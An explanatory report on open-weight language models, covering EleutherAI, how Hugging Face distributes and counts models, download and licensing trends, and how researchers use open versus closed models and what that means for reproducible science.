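EleutherAI still runs mainly on Discord. Phang and colleagues describe how a project starts when a member gets curious about something, tries a few experiments, recruits others, and then asks for a share of the group's computing. Nearly all the discussion is written and open to anyone, and it covers failures, which laboratories seldom publish. Some newcomers with little background in computer science led projects within weeks. The drawbacks are that volunteers lose interest, that other laboratories can publish an idea first, and that the group can't vet a public conversation for dangerous information as it can a finished model.

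A shortage of money has shaped the models. Black and colleagues could not test different training settings on a 20-billion-parameter model, so they estimated the learning rate from the values OpenAI had published for a smaller and a larger GPT-3. They also found, too late in training to restart, that a mistake in their code gave each layer two normalisation steps instead of one. Small experiments later suggested that the mistake did no harm.

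EleutherAI has always depended on borrowed computers, and Huang notes that non-profits also struggle to keep skilled people because industry pays much more. Public supercomputers are one alternative. At the time of Biderman's statement, the group shared a grant to use those at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with the Canadian institute Mila and the German non-profit LAION. Biderman called it the only major grant of its kind and asked the senators to fund the national computing programme NAIRR.

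Companies and better-funded institutes have since released much larger models, and EleutherAI has given up competing on size. It now concentrates on studying models, on safeguards for open weights, and on tools and data that others can use. In June 2025 it announced the EvalEval Coalition, which it founded with Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh to work on evaluation. Its annual Summer of Open AI Research, on which it published a retrospective in May 2026, pairs newcomers with mentors. It also runs an Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator with FAR.AI, a research non-profit.

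In June 2025 EleutherAI released the first version of the Common Pile, a training corpus of openly licensed text, so Books3 could not have been included. Biderman had told the senators that developers privately say they want to disclose more about their training data but hold back because copyright law is unclear. Developers can publish openly licensed text alongside their models at much less legal risk.

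## How does Hugging Face turn released models into usable ones?

A model's weights are large tables of numbers, and running the model also requires a program that matches each table to its part of the network. Google published BERT in 2018 with code for TensorFlow, its own software for building neural networks, and OpenAI's code for GPT-2 needed TensorFlow too. Many academics preferred Facebook's PyTorch and would have had to rewrite each network before using it. Hugging Face, a start-up that had begun with a chatbot app, did the rewriting for them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) traces the company's model-sharing site to 2019, when it distributed PyTorch versions of BERT and GPT-2.

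Converting a model is fiddly, but it involves no training and only one person has to do it. A script copies each table of weights into the matching part of the PyTorch network, renames it, and swaps rows with columns wherever the original framework and PyTorch store them differently. The programmer then runs the same sentence through both versions and checks that the outputs agree.

### From upload to first run

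The company's Transformers library is a free Python package that holds the code for hundreds of model designs behind one set of commands. Its website, the Hub, stores the models. Each model can also have a model card, a page of documentation written by whoever uploaded it. IBM's Granite 3.1, an open-weight language model, shows how these fit together. Its 8-billion-parameter version reaches a researcher like this:

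1. IBM creates a repository (a folder that keeps its version history) on the Hub. It uploads the weights, the tokeniser's vocabulary, and a short configuration file that names the network's design and gives its dimensions, such as the number of layers.
2. IBM writes the model card. The card opens with a few lines that software can read, giving the licence, the languages, the task and any parent model, and goes on in ordinary prose. The Hub uses the opening lines for its search filters and to link related models.
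3. The researcher finds the model, checks the licence, and passes the repository's name to Transformers in a line of Python.
4. The library reads the configuration file, builds an empty network of the right shape, downloads about 16 GB of weights and fills the network in. It keeps a copy on disk, so the next run downloads nothing.
5. The library turns the researcher's prompt into tokens, runs the model and turns the output back into text.

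To try a different model, the researcher usually only has to change the name in step 3.

If a model's design is too new for the library, the uploader can supply their own code, and the researcher has to decide whether to trust it. Older weights files carry a similar risk, because their format can run hidden commands when a program opens them. Hugging Face's own format, safetensors, avoids this risk by storing only the numbers and a description of them. Some owners, including Meta with its Llama models, require people to accept conditions or share contact details before downloading. Longpre and colleagues put such gated models at 3.6% of downloads in 2025.

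The documentation is the weakest part. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected every model card on the Hub and found that only 67% of models had one. Half of those cards had fewer than about 240 words. Users can often still run a model without a card, since step 4 doesn't depend on it, but they have little idea what the model was made from or what it is for.

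### BigScience and Open-R1

Hugging Face has also coordinated work on models themselves. In May 2021 it began BigScience, a year-long workshop in which more than 1,000 volunteer researchers from about 250 institutions planned a large language model in public. The French state gave the project a grant worth roughly €3 million for computing on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. The workshop produced BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, a billion more than GPT-3. The workshop trained it on 384 GPUs from March to July 2022, using text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

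BLOOM gave outsiders a model the size of GPT-3 whose weights they could download. BigScience later fine-tuned it to follow instructions in many languages, and the Petals developers ran it on volunteers' computers. But BLOOM soon became outdated. It was trained on about 366 billion tokens of text, roughly as much as EleutherAI used for a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Seven months after BLOOM's release, Meta announced a LLaMA model about a third of its size that had been trained on almost four times as much text and was much stronger in English.

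Open-R1 started from the opposite position, with a strong model already available. DeepSeek had published R1's weights in January 2025 and described its method, but kept the training data and code. About a week later Hugging Face announced that it would rebuild the missing parts with anyone who wanted to help. The plan had three stages:

- reproduce DeepSeek's small students by collecting reasoning text from R1;
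- reproduce the reinforcement learning that had taught the model to reason;
- combine the two and take an ordinary base model all the way to a reasoning model.

For mathematics, the project had R1 write two solutions to each of about 400,000 problems, checked the final answers (mostly with a program), and kept the roughly 220,000 problems with at least one correct solution. By May 2025 it had 350,000 checked solutions in mathematics, code and science, and declared the first stage complete.

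But the first stage is output-only distillation. It needs R1 to write replacements for the unpublished samples DeepSeek used to train its student models. It doesn't recover how DeepSeek made R1, which the later stages were meant to do.

### Who makes the models that people download?

The Hub's logs are the longest record of which open models people download. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, obtained weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They analysed 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, though the paper's introduction gives the download total as 1.7 billion.

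Raw counts would have been misleading, since software fetches models far more often than people do. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, downloads a tiny 2022 model from Meta every time its developers' automatic tests run, for example. The researchers filtered the data in three ways:

- They counted one download per user, per model, per day.
- They dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the Hub but only 2.4% of the downloads.
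- For most trends they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. After that, they argue, automatic traffic swamps the signal.

The one-year limit is a judgement call, so a later draft of *Economies of Open Intelligence* repeats the analysis with a six-month limit and with no limit. The broad pattern stays the same, although old models such as BERT get far too much weight when there is no limit.

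The Hub records little about each model's type, so Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models from each week, 2,875 in all, and paid trained annotators to look up how each was made. The table shows shares of downloads within that group, which accounts for about half of all downloads.

| Share of downloads | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
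| Models from individual users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Models from online communities | 0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Models from universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Quantized models | 0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Training data named and public | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| No information on training data | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of Hugging Face downloads. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, models of its type grew from under 1% of downloads to 20% within a year, and thousands of hobbyists trained small add-ons for particular artistic styles. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about a fifth to more than half. By 2025, the three American companies accounted for only a small share.

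To measure this spreading-out, Longpre and colleagues borrowed an index that economists use for monopolies, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. It adds up the squares of the market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The concentration index is 0.1 when ten developers each have 10% of downloads, and 0.4 when one has 60% and four have 10% each. The index fell for models, developers and countries, then rose in 2025 as downloads shifted toward two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, those two had 14% of downloads. China as a whole had 17.1% and the United States 15.8%.

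Those national figures credit each download to whoever uploaded the file. One of the ten most downloaded new models was a compressed copy of Meta's Llama 3.2, uploaded by an online group that repackages models, so its downloads don't count as American. The United States still lost its lead when the researchers credited downloads to the original developers, so the decline is real, but the 15.8% understates how much people use American models.

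The most popular uploader of new models was lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of downloads. It converts other people's models into files for LM Studio, an app that runs them on a personal computer. Two similar groups, comfy and mlx-community, convert models for an image-generation program and for Apple's chips, respectively, and had another 8% between them. For someone with a laptop, these volunteers do as much as the original developer to make a model usable. They also choose how coarsely to round the weights, so a researcher who downloads their copy gets weights rounded to that precision.

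### Does the fall in disclosed training data mean what it seems to?

Training data was public for 79.3% of model downloads up to 2022 and for about 39% in 2025. Longpre and colleagues see this as a sharp loss of transparency, and note that for the first time people downloaded more models without the necessary data documentation than with it.

Disclosure labels are harder to interpret for derivative models because the annotators looked only at the data used to make the derivative. A fine-tuned version of BERT counts as undisclosed if it doesn't mention its own extra data, even though BERT's training data is public. A public fine-tuning set is enough for a fine-tuned Llama to count as disclosed, even though Llama's original training data isn't public. Model cards for quantized copies may have no data to report, since rounding the weights needs little or none.

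Quantized models' share of downloads rose by 8.4 points between 2024 and 2025, while disclosure fell by 13.7, so their growth could account for a good part of that year's drop. It can't explain the earlier drop of nearly 26 points, because quantized models were still under 4% of downloads in 2024. Other derivatives may have contributed to that, but the leading developers have also become more secretive. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of its training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

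Open-use licences covered 54.1% of downloads in 2023 and 55.1% in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues' table, although their paper describes these licences as in steep decline. The share for models with no documented licence rose more clearly, from 17.3% to 31.2%.

### Families of models

Laufer and colleagues studied how models on Hugging Face descend from one another, using a snapshot of 1.86 million models. When an uploader names a parent model in the opening lines of the model card, the Hub records the link. Together, these links form a family tree.

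IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants. Eighteen came directly from the base model, thirteen of them quantized copies and five fine-tuned versions. Only two of these eighteen, both fine-tuned versions, had descendants, and the family spanned five generations. Other families are far larger, and the ten largest all grew along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again, as new products often do.

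The researchers then asked whether relatives resemble each other. They turned each model's metadata (its tags, licence, languages, task and so on) into a list of word counts, gave rare words more weight, and compared two lists a and b by the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Two identical lists score 1, and two with no words in common score 0. Members of a family scored higher than models picked at random. More surprisingly, two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. In a population that changed at random, the parent would be the closer relative. Laufer and colleagues infer that fine-tuners tend to change the same things in the same direction:

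- Licences move from restrictive commercial ones to permissive ones.
- Models that handle many languages give way to models that handle only English.
- Model cards get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

The comparison covers the models' labels and never runs the models, so it doesn't show that sibling models behave alike. Some of the resemblance may come from people using the same fine-tuning software, which fills in the same fields. The change in licences still matters in practice, because a derivative of a Llama model sometimes carries a more permissive licence than Meta's terms allow. A researcher who reads only the derivative's card may be relying on a permission that the uploader had no right to give.

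The trees are also incomplete because they depend on uploaders naming the parent model. If an uploader doesn't name one, the model looks like an original.

### Three million models

The Hub has grown quickly since both studies. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models. Its summer report, as 华尔街见闻 summarised it, put the number of models at 2.43 million in January and 2.96 million at the end of July, or about 2,500 new models a day. The autumn report lists more than 3 million models, a million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces (small apps that run on the site), according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories in September 2026.

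Very few of these models see much use. The summer report found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while about 44,000 models (1.5%) accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. The spring report says the top 200 models accounted for 49.6% of downloads, but this is probably an error, because Longpre and colleagues give the same figure for the 2,875 models that made the top 200 in at least one week.

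Downloads are concentrated in a small number of models. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* looked at the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The top ten had 24.8% of the group's downloads and the top 100 had 53.4%. The most downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 255 million. It is a very small model that turns sentences into vectors so that software can search them by meaning, and it can't hold a conversation.

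Models like that one help explain why 83% of all downloads go to models under a billion parameters. The median downloaded model grew from 326 million parameters in 2023 to 406 million in 2025, while the mean rose from 827 million to 20.8 billion. A few very large models are enough to raise the mean this way. If 99 people download a 400-million-parameter model and one downloads a trillion-parameter model, the mean is about 10.4 billion.

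Small models' lead in downloads shrinks when individual models are compared. There are many more small models than large ones, and automatic systems download them constantly. Hugging Face's spring report cites a calculation that compares the ten most popular models in each size class. A typical model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times the downloads of a typical model above 100 billion. The gap is modest given that the larger model needs at least 200 GB of memory at 16 bits.

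Large open models are also increasingly derived from the same earlier models. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantized or converted versions of Chinese ones. Nvidia and AMD, which each published more than 200 new repositories, largely adapt models to run well on their own chips. Qwen alone had more than 170,000 derivatives by the autumn, up from 113,000 in the spring.

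### What does a download measure?

A download records that someone's computer fetched a model's files. That person may have run the saved copy once, every day, or never. A university that stores one copy for 200 students can register as one download, while a badly configured test program can register as thousands. Download counts also exclude use through an API. Friedman also points out that they are a poor guide to where computing money goes, since a model fetched a million times may need almost no computing to run.

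The later draft of *Economies of Open Intelligence* treats downloads as a proxy for "relative attention and reuse", not for deployment or revenue. It also considers other measures. OpenRouter, a service that passes queries on to many models, publishes data on which models people use, but its customers are a narrow group and its figures favour models that have no API elsewhere. Mentions in papers and in software projects each cover a smaller part of model use.

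Small decisions about counting also change the results a great deal. Longpre and colleagues counted 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads by August 2025, but the summer 2026 figures imply only about 426,000. Lifetime downloads cannot go down, so unless people deleted hundreds of thousands of these models in between, the two counts used different rules. Estimates of China's share also vary. Longpre and colleagues put it at 17.1% for the year to August 2025, while Hugging Face's spring report gives 41% for roughly the following period without explaining the calculation. Some of the increase is surely real, and some would result from crediting repackaged copies to the original developer.

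The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact download counts. Lambert and Brand (2026) followed only about 1,500 main language models, leaving out the mass of small derivatives, and also found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and that the gap then widened. Agreement across several ways of counting makes the ranking more credible, but a 20% difference in downloads between two models means very little.

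### Relying on one company

Hugging Face, a private company, stores most open models, maintains the library that loads them, and keeps the only full record of their use. Outsiders can normally see a model's downloads for the past 30 days. Longpre and colleagues could go back five years because they had access to internal logs, and four of the paper's nine authors are Hugging Face employees. They published the cleaned data, so others can check the analysis but not the underlying logs. The data also leaves out models that were no longer on the public site when they collected it.

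Hugging Face has a commercial interest in how this record looks because it sells subscriptions to companies. In its spring report, it notes that customers have been upgrading their subscriptions and argues that organisations relying only on closed systems often pay more and have less flexibility. That may well be right, but the company benefits if readers believe it. Its reports also include the figures least favourable to its case, such as the share of models that hardly anyone downloads and the fall in disclosed training data, which is some reason to trust the rest.

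Missing metadata is a more everyday problem. Only 23.6% of models had their number of parameters recorded in a standard field. Longpre and colleagues estimated it for the others from the size of the files, which raised the coverage to 98%. When they checked the estimate, it accounted for 86% of the variation. It can't be exact because an 8 GB file could hold 4 billion parameters at 16 bits or 16 billion at 4 bits. The Hub began recording when each model was created only in March 2022, and gave every older model that month's date. Uploaders also fill in the licence, the parent and the languages, so their mistakes carry over into every study of the Hub.

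Depending on one site is also a security risk. Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face CEO* that Hugging Face's own systems were breached in July 2026 and that the company used a Chinese model to help investigate.

If Hugging Face failed or changed its terms, anyone who had downloaded a model would still have it, and others could maintain the Transformers library because it has an open-source licence. The model cards, the links between parent models and their derivatives, the download history, and the storage, on which even Ai2 depends, would be much harder to replace.

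## Do researchers use open models, and has that changed what they study?

Download counts don't distinguish a scientist's computer from a company's test program, so several groups have searched published papers for the models used. They found that researchers use open models heavily. It is much harder to show that companies' release of these models has changed what researchers study.

### Who built the largest models before 2023

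Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, measured how far universities had dropped out of building large models. They took a database of about 650 notable models and selected the quarter that used the most computing for their period. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Company teams working alone built about 81% of them in 2022. Academics working alone built only one of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year. Counting widely deployed products as notable could have favoured companies, so Besiroglu and colleagues included only models that set records, had historical importance or attracted many citations.

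They also counted words such as "GPU", "billion" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers from 25 subfields of machine learning. From 2012 to 2021, a 10% rise in these words in a subfield was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by academic-only teams. In language modelling the fall was 2.76%. Some of these academics were still working on the subject but with company researchers, so their papers no longer counted as academic-only.

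Besiroglu and colleagues expected academics who couldn't build large models to study the ones that companies gave away, and tested this on BERT. They searched the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for BERT and two related models, and kept those that studied or modified one of these models rather than only using it for comparison. The number of such papers more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, when it reached 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers.

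This is modest evidence. Google published BERT only in late 2018, so the 2019 count was bound to be low. Researchers would probably have adopted any important new method over the same period. The count also does not separate academics from company researchers.

### Half a million papers across the sciences

Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, looked at science as a whole. They listed 1,629 foundation models released by 2024, meaning costly pretrained models that others can adapt to many tasks, and found 522,248 papers that cited at least one. Since a citation may be a passing mention, they had GPT-4.1 mini read 1.4 million citations, each with three sentences of context, and sort them into three classes:

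- background, where the authors only mention the model;
- use, where they run it without changing its weights;
- customization, where they train it further, for example by fine-tuning.

Trišović and colleagues call use and customization together "adoption". They checked the classifier against hand-labelled sentences and lowered their totals to correct for its errors. Without this correction, they would have overstated customization by 124%. Counting every citation as adoption would have overstated adoption by 160%.

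By 2024, about 1.5% of all publications adopted a foundation model, up from 0.06% in 2016. The share was 38% in linguistics and 19% in computer science. Since 2019, 78% of the adopted models have been open-weight.

That figure is weak evidence that scientists prefer open models, because it is close to the share of available models that were open. Of the 1,629 models, developers published the weights of 48%, offered 8.6% only through an API, and never released 26%. The status of the rest is unknown. So about 85% of the models known to be available to outsiders were open, and scientists choosing among them at random would have picked open ones slightly more often than they did.

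Researchers customized the model in 40% of adoptions of open models and 18% of adoptions of closed ones. Much of this gap is expected, because outsiders can customize a closed model only through whatever fine-tuning service its owner sells. But researchers who have a model's weights don't always customize it. In chemistry, 89% of adopted models were open, and only 13% of adopting papers customized one. More than half of chemistry's adoptions were of AlphaFold 2, a protein structure predictor that most chemists use without modification. In linguistics, where a similar share of adopted models were open (86%), 47% of adopting papers customized one.

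Scientists also use much smaller models than developers now build. In 2015 the average model scientists adopted was 5.4 times larger than the average model built that year, but by 2024 the average model built was 6.9 times larger than the average one adopted. Nearly three-quarters of adopted models had fewer than a billion parameters, a pattern also seen in Hugging Face downloads.

The ratio exaggerates how far scientists avoid large models. The adopted models were on average three to six years old, depending on the field, and models were much smaller then, so a scientist with no preference about size would still have ended up with a small one. The average for models built also appears to include models that only their developers could use. And many scientists who count cells or classify satellite photographs don't need a model with a hundred billion parameters. Image models accounted for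 62% of adoptions over the whole period, and ResNet-152, an image classifier from 2015, was among the most popular.

Closed models were catching up fast. From 2020 to 2023, their use grew by 423% a year, compared with 24% for open models, and their customization grew by 181% a year, compared with 19%. At these rates, use of closed models rose roughly 143-fold over the three years, and use of open models roughly doubled. Closed models started from a tiny base, because OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 only in June 2020. But Trišović and colleagues found that much of the growth came from language models with more than 100 billion parameters, which suggests that scientists do use very large models when someone else runs them.

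They list several limits. Their database covers mainly English-language papers, and they could read only the open-access ones, so they weighted these to represent the rest. The records for 2024 were incomplete, so the growth rates stop at 2023. They also miss anyone who used a model without citing it, or who cited it once in passing and used it later in the paper. These omissions may hide a good deal of chatbot use, as authors can easily name ChatGPT without citing a paper about it.

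### Which language models appear in papers

In language research, use of open and closed models is much closer to equal. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to list every model used in 74,029 papers published from 2018 to June 2026 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. A manual check of 100 papers put the accuracy at 94.6%. *Position* (2025), a paper about language models in healthcare, more crudely counts preprints that name a specific model in the title or abstract.

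| Count | Papers | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 42,019 language-processing papers, 2023 to June 2026 | 53.6% use one | 47.8% use one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic |
| *Position* | 6,198 preprints naming a specific model, to June 2024 | 52% name one | 63% name one |

The rows add up to more than 100% because many papers involve both kinds. Closed models do better in the second count, perhaps because authors put a famous model in the title even when they tested several others. In the first count, OpenAI's models appeared in 95% of the papers that used a closed model. Meta's appeared in about two-thirds of those that used an open one, followed by Alibaba's Qwen models and those of the French company Mistral.

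Dong and colleagues do not record what each model was used for. A paper that studies a fine-tuned Llama and uses GPT-4 to grade the answers would count once in each column. The shares are therefore a better measure of which models researchers depend on than of which ones they study.

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examines what researchers do with model weights. Miller and colleagues searched the most-cited papers that mention any of eight open model families, such as GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, and found 258 in which the researchers needed the weights. Of these, 67% fine-tuned a model, 27% examined its internals, 27% compressed it, and 8% continued its pre-training on a large new body of text. In 137 papers that used closed models, nearly all the researchers only sent prompts and studied the answers. None of the papers in the original closed-model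 sample fine-tuned GPT-4 or Claude 3, and Miller and colleagues had to look elsewhere to find eight that fine-tuned an older OpenAI model.

The contrast is partly built into the method, because they excluded papers that only prompted an open model, so their percentages don't measure how most people use open models. The percentages do show that researchers do a wide range of work that closed models don't currently allow. For example, researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on chemistry problems, and one of them beat GPT-4 on many chemistry tasks. In safety research, one group used a model's internal gradients to design images that made it produce an output the attackers chose, with a success rate above 80%.

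The 18% customization rate reported by Trišović and colleagues also looks high given the lack of fine-tuning among the closed-model papers. Both figures could be right, because their sample includes closed models of every kind, not just two language-model families.

Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, relies on a few small models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, uses four models from companies (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small). GPT-2 Small is included partly because many earlier papers studied it, but *MIB* warns that it may rely on quite different mechanisms from larger models. The survey published with NNsight likewise found that most recent papers on model internals used weak models.

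### Working with four GPUs

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, identified 5,889 foundation model papers accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Llama was the model family the papers used most. The median paper used four GPUs, but the average was 46 because a few projects used far more. These GPU figures are rough, since only about one paper in six gave the number. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors. In the 140 cases where they could compare survey answers with the papers, 46% of respondents had used more GPUs than they had reported in print.

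Academic budgets are consistent with this. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no money for cloud computing. Most used their GPUs to fine-tune models, run them or train small ones, and 17% had pre-trained a model with fewer than a billion parameters. The survey recruited by word of mouth and social media, so the sample may not be representative. An earlier survey of natural language processing researchers, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), found that 87.8% of respondents had access to only 9.7% of the GPUs, or about five each.

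These budgets explain much of researchers' choice of open models. At 16 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB and fits on an RTX 3090, a 24 GB desktop card common among the academics in the 2024 survey. A 13-billion-parameter model takes 26 GB and doesn't fit. Dong and colleagues found models with 7 billion parameters in 12,198 papers and models with 8 billion in 8,826, but models with 13 billion in only 3,694. Models with 70 billion appeared in 4,605. The choice also depends on which sizes companies publish, and Meta released Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and nothing in between.

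Academics could do more pre-training than they do. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps on various machines and estimated that four Nvidia A100 GPUs could reproduce the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model in 18 days. EleutherAI originally trained it on 64 GPUs for three days, using nearly three times as much GPU time. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia would take the same four GPUs 170 days, longer than most students could wait.

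Researchers in richer countries tend to use open-weight language models in a larger share of their papers. Dong and colleagues found that, in each year they examined, countries where this share was 10 percentage points higher had 20% to 33% higher GDP per person. In 2025, poorer countries leaned towards older models of BERT's generation. The use of closed models had the weakest link with income, which makes sense because someone paying for an API needs no GPUs. These are only correlations, but they suggest that publishing weights mostly helps people who already have the machines to run them.

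### Did releasing the models change the research?

A researcher may choose an open model because it costs little to run, fits on four GPUs, or makes results comparable with earlier papers that used it. These reasons would lead to heavy use of open models even if openness itself made no difference. Showing that the release of open models changed research would require knowing what the same people would have studied without it.

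The link between large models and successful papers has a similar weakness. Trišović and colleagues found that papers adopting a model ten times larger had 1.2 times as many citations and appeared in slightly more prestigious journals. They controlled for field and year of publication but apparently not for who wrote the paper. A well-funded group can afford larger models, and it may also have better-known authors, more staff and more ambitious projects. Hao and colleagues found a similar link between computing power and citations, and acknowledge that reputation and institutional resources probably contribute. Comparing papers by the same group that used models of different sizes would be a better test.

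Biology offers a good precedent for isolating the effect of openness. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements that made certain genetically engineered mice cheaper and easier for academics to obtain. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, compared later research that built on those mice with research on engineered mice that the agreements did not cover. The method, known as difference-in-differences, can be written as

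effect = (after − before, for what was opened) − (after − before, for what was not)

Suppose papers on mice that were opened to researchers rose from 100 a year to 180, while papers on the other mice rose from 100 to 150. The estimated effect of openness is 80 − 50 = 30 papers a year, assuming that papers on both groups would otherwise have grown by the same amount. Murray and colleagues found that openness increased follow-on research, brought in new researchers and led to more varied lines of work.

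This is harder to do with language models because most open models are open from the day they appear, so there is no earlier period to compare, whereas biologists were already using the mice before the rules changed. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, tried the method on Meta's release of LLaMA and found that language-model researchers became significantly more active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This result is hard to interpret because Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, and ChatGPT must have drawn a lot of effort into language models whether or not anyone had LLaMA's weights. Comparing these researchers with people in other fields wouldn't remove that influence, because ChatGPT affected language-model researchers most. GitHub activity also measures only how much people do, so it doesn't show which questions they ask.

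A lottery would give a cleaner answer. A developer that planned to publish a model could give early access to qualified applicants, assigning them at random to four groups:

- access through an API;
- access through an API, plus free GPU time;
- the weights;
- the weights, plus free GPU time.

Everyone would work on the same model, so its size, quality and fame could not explain any difference between the groups. Comparing people who had the weights with people who had an API, among those with free GPU time, would measure the effect of openness, while comparing people with and without GPU time would measure the effect of money. Applicants would write down their planned questions before the draw, so the organisers could see who later changed their questions. OpenAI's early sharing of GPT-2 with selected partners came close to this, but without the random assignment.

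The experiment would not measure effects that arise only when everybody has the weights, such as shared software and thousands of derivative models. Measuring these would take a study like the one on mice, ideally of a model that was available only through an API for at least a year before its owner released its weights for reasons unrelated to how widely it was used.

### Do free models steer researchers?

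Besiroglu and colleagues suspect that companies can influence what academics study through what they give away. When Meta released its OPT models in 2022, it hoped that outsiders would help make such models more robust, less biased and less toxic. A company can also gain from free testing and from recruits who already know its tools. Habibi argues that large technology companies have the most to gain, because they can build outsiders' improvements into many products. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, similarly spoke of building advances in generative AI into all of the company's products.

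Some of the research fits these interests. Fine-tuning and compression, which are common in the papers Miller and colleagues examined, make a company's model more useful at no cost to the company. Hao and colleagues classed 49% of papers on foundation models as work on running them, 36% as work on adapting them after pre-training and only 13% as work on pre-training itself. Academics with four GPUs would probably do little research on pre-training anyway, so the figures can't show that companies caused the imbalance.

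Commercial strategy also affects which models academics can study. Habibi found that for every 10 points by which a new model beat the best existing open model on a 100-point benchmark, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish the weights. Researchers who need weights therefore tend to work on models that are no longer ahead, and may spend time on faults the leading models don't share.

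One argument against the idea that companies steer research by releasing models is that they can't control what people do with the weights after downloading them. The attack that used specially designed images embarrasses developers of the kind of model it targets, and OpenAI gains little commercially from the years of work on GPT-2 Small's attention heads. To test for steering, one could compare the topics of papers that use company models with the topics of papers that use non-profit models of similar size and date, such as EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo. If the topics were much the same, hardware and fashion would be more likely than company strategy to explain what researchers study.

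Closed models give their owners more direct influence. Dong and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI filter some requests about biological, chemical and nuclear subjects. The filters guard against misuse, but they can also block legitimate research, and the scientists affected can't change them. One company's models appear in 95% of the papers that use closed models, so its decisions about prices and filters affect a large part of the field at once.

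## How open must a model be for research on it to hold up?

A filter that researchers can't see or switch off also makes their results harder to interpret. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) work out which scientific claims researchers can still support without this kind of information about a model. They consider claims about how a model will behave in future and exclude researchers who only use a chatbot to polish their prose.

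The paper defines a closed model strictly, as a system that takes in text, processes it out of view and returns text, like ChatGPT in a browser. An API may offer more, such as a choice of version or a few probabilities, but the paper argues that these extras rarely solve the problems. Catherine Arnett, one of its lead authors, works at EleutherAI, which has an obvious stake in the answer.

### Versions that change or vanish

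A published result is useful to others only if the model's name still refers to the same model, and companies have sometimes updated their models without announcing it. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could tell if a number was prime, in which performance varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. A model's score on a list of primes would collapse, without any loss of ability, if its usual guess changed from "prime" to "not prime". Whatever the cause, anyone relying on the March score in June would have been wrong.

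API users can often request a dated version of a model, which avoids most of the unannounced changes until the company retires that version. Both versions of GPT-3.5 used in the prime-number test are no longer available, so nobody can repeat it. Michaelov and colleagues would accept a closed model for some purposes if its owner let users choose an exact version, kept old versions available for a reasonable period and credibly assured them of both, but they know of no company that meets these conditions.

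A downloaded model file stays the same, but its output can vary. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* points out that an exact rerun may also need the same tokeniser, configuration, software, hardware and sampling settings. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that researchers without GPUs use a company that hosts open-weight models, and say this solves the versioning problem. That seems right only if the host states which file it runs and the precision to which it has rounded the weights, because a copy rounded to 4 bits makes somewhat different predictions from the original.

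### Parts that outsiders can't see

A commercial chatbot combines one or more language models with other software, which may include a hidden system prompt (instructions the company places before the user's text), web search and output filters. This makes it uncertain which part is responsible for a given response, which Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem.

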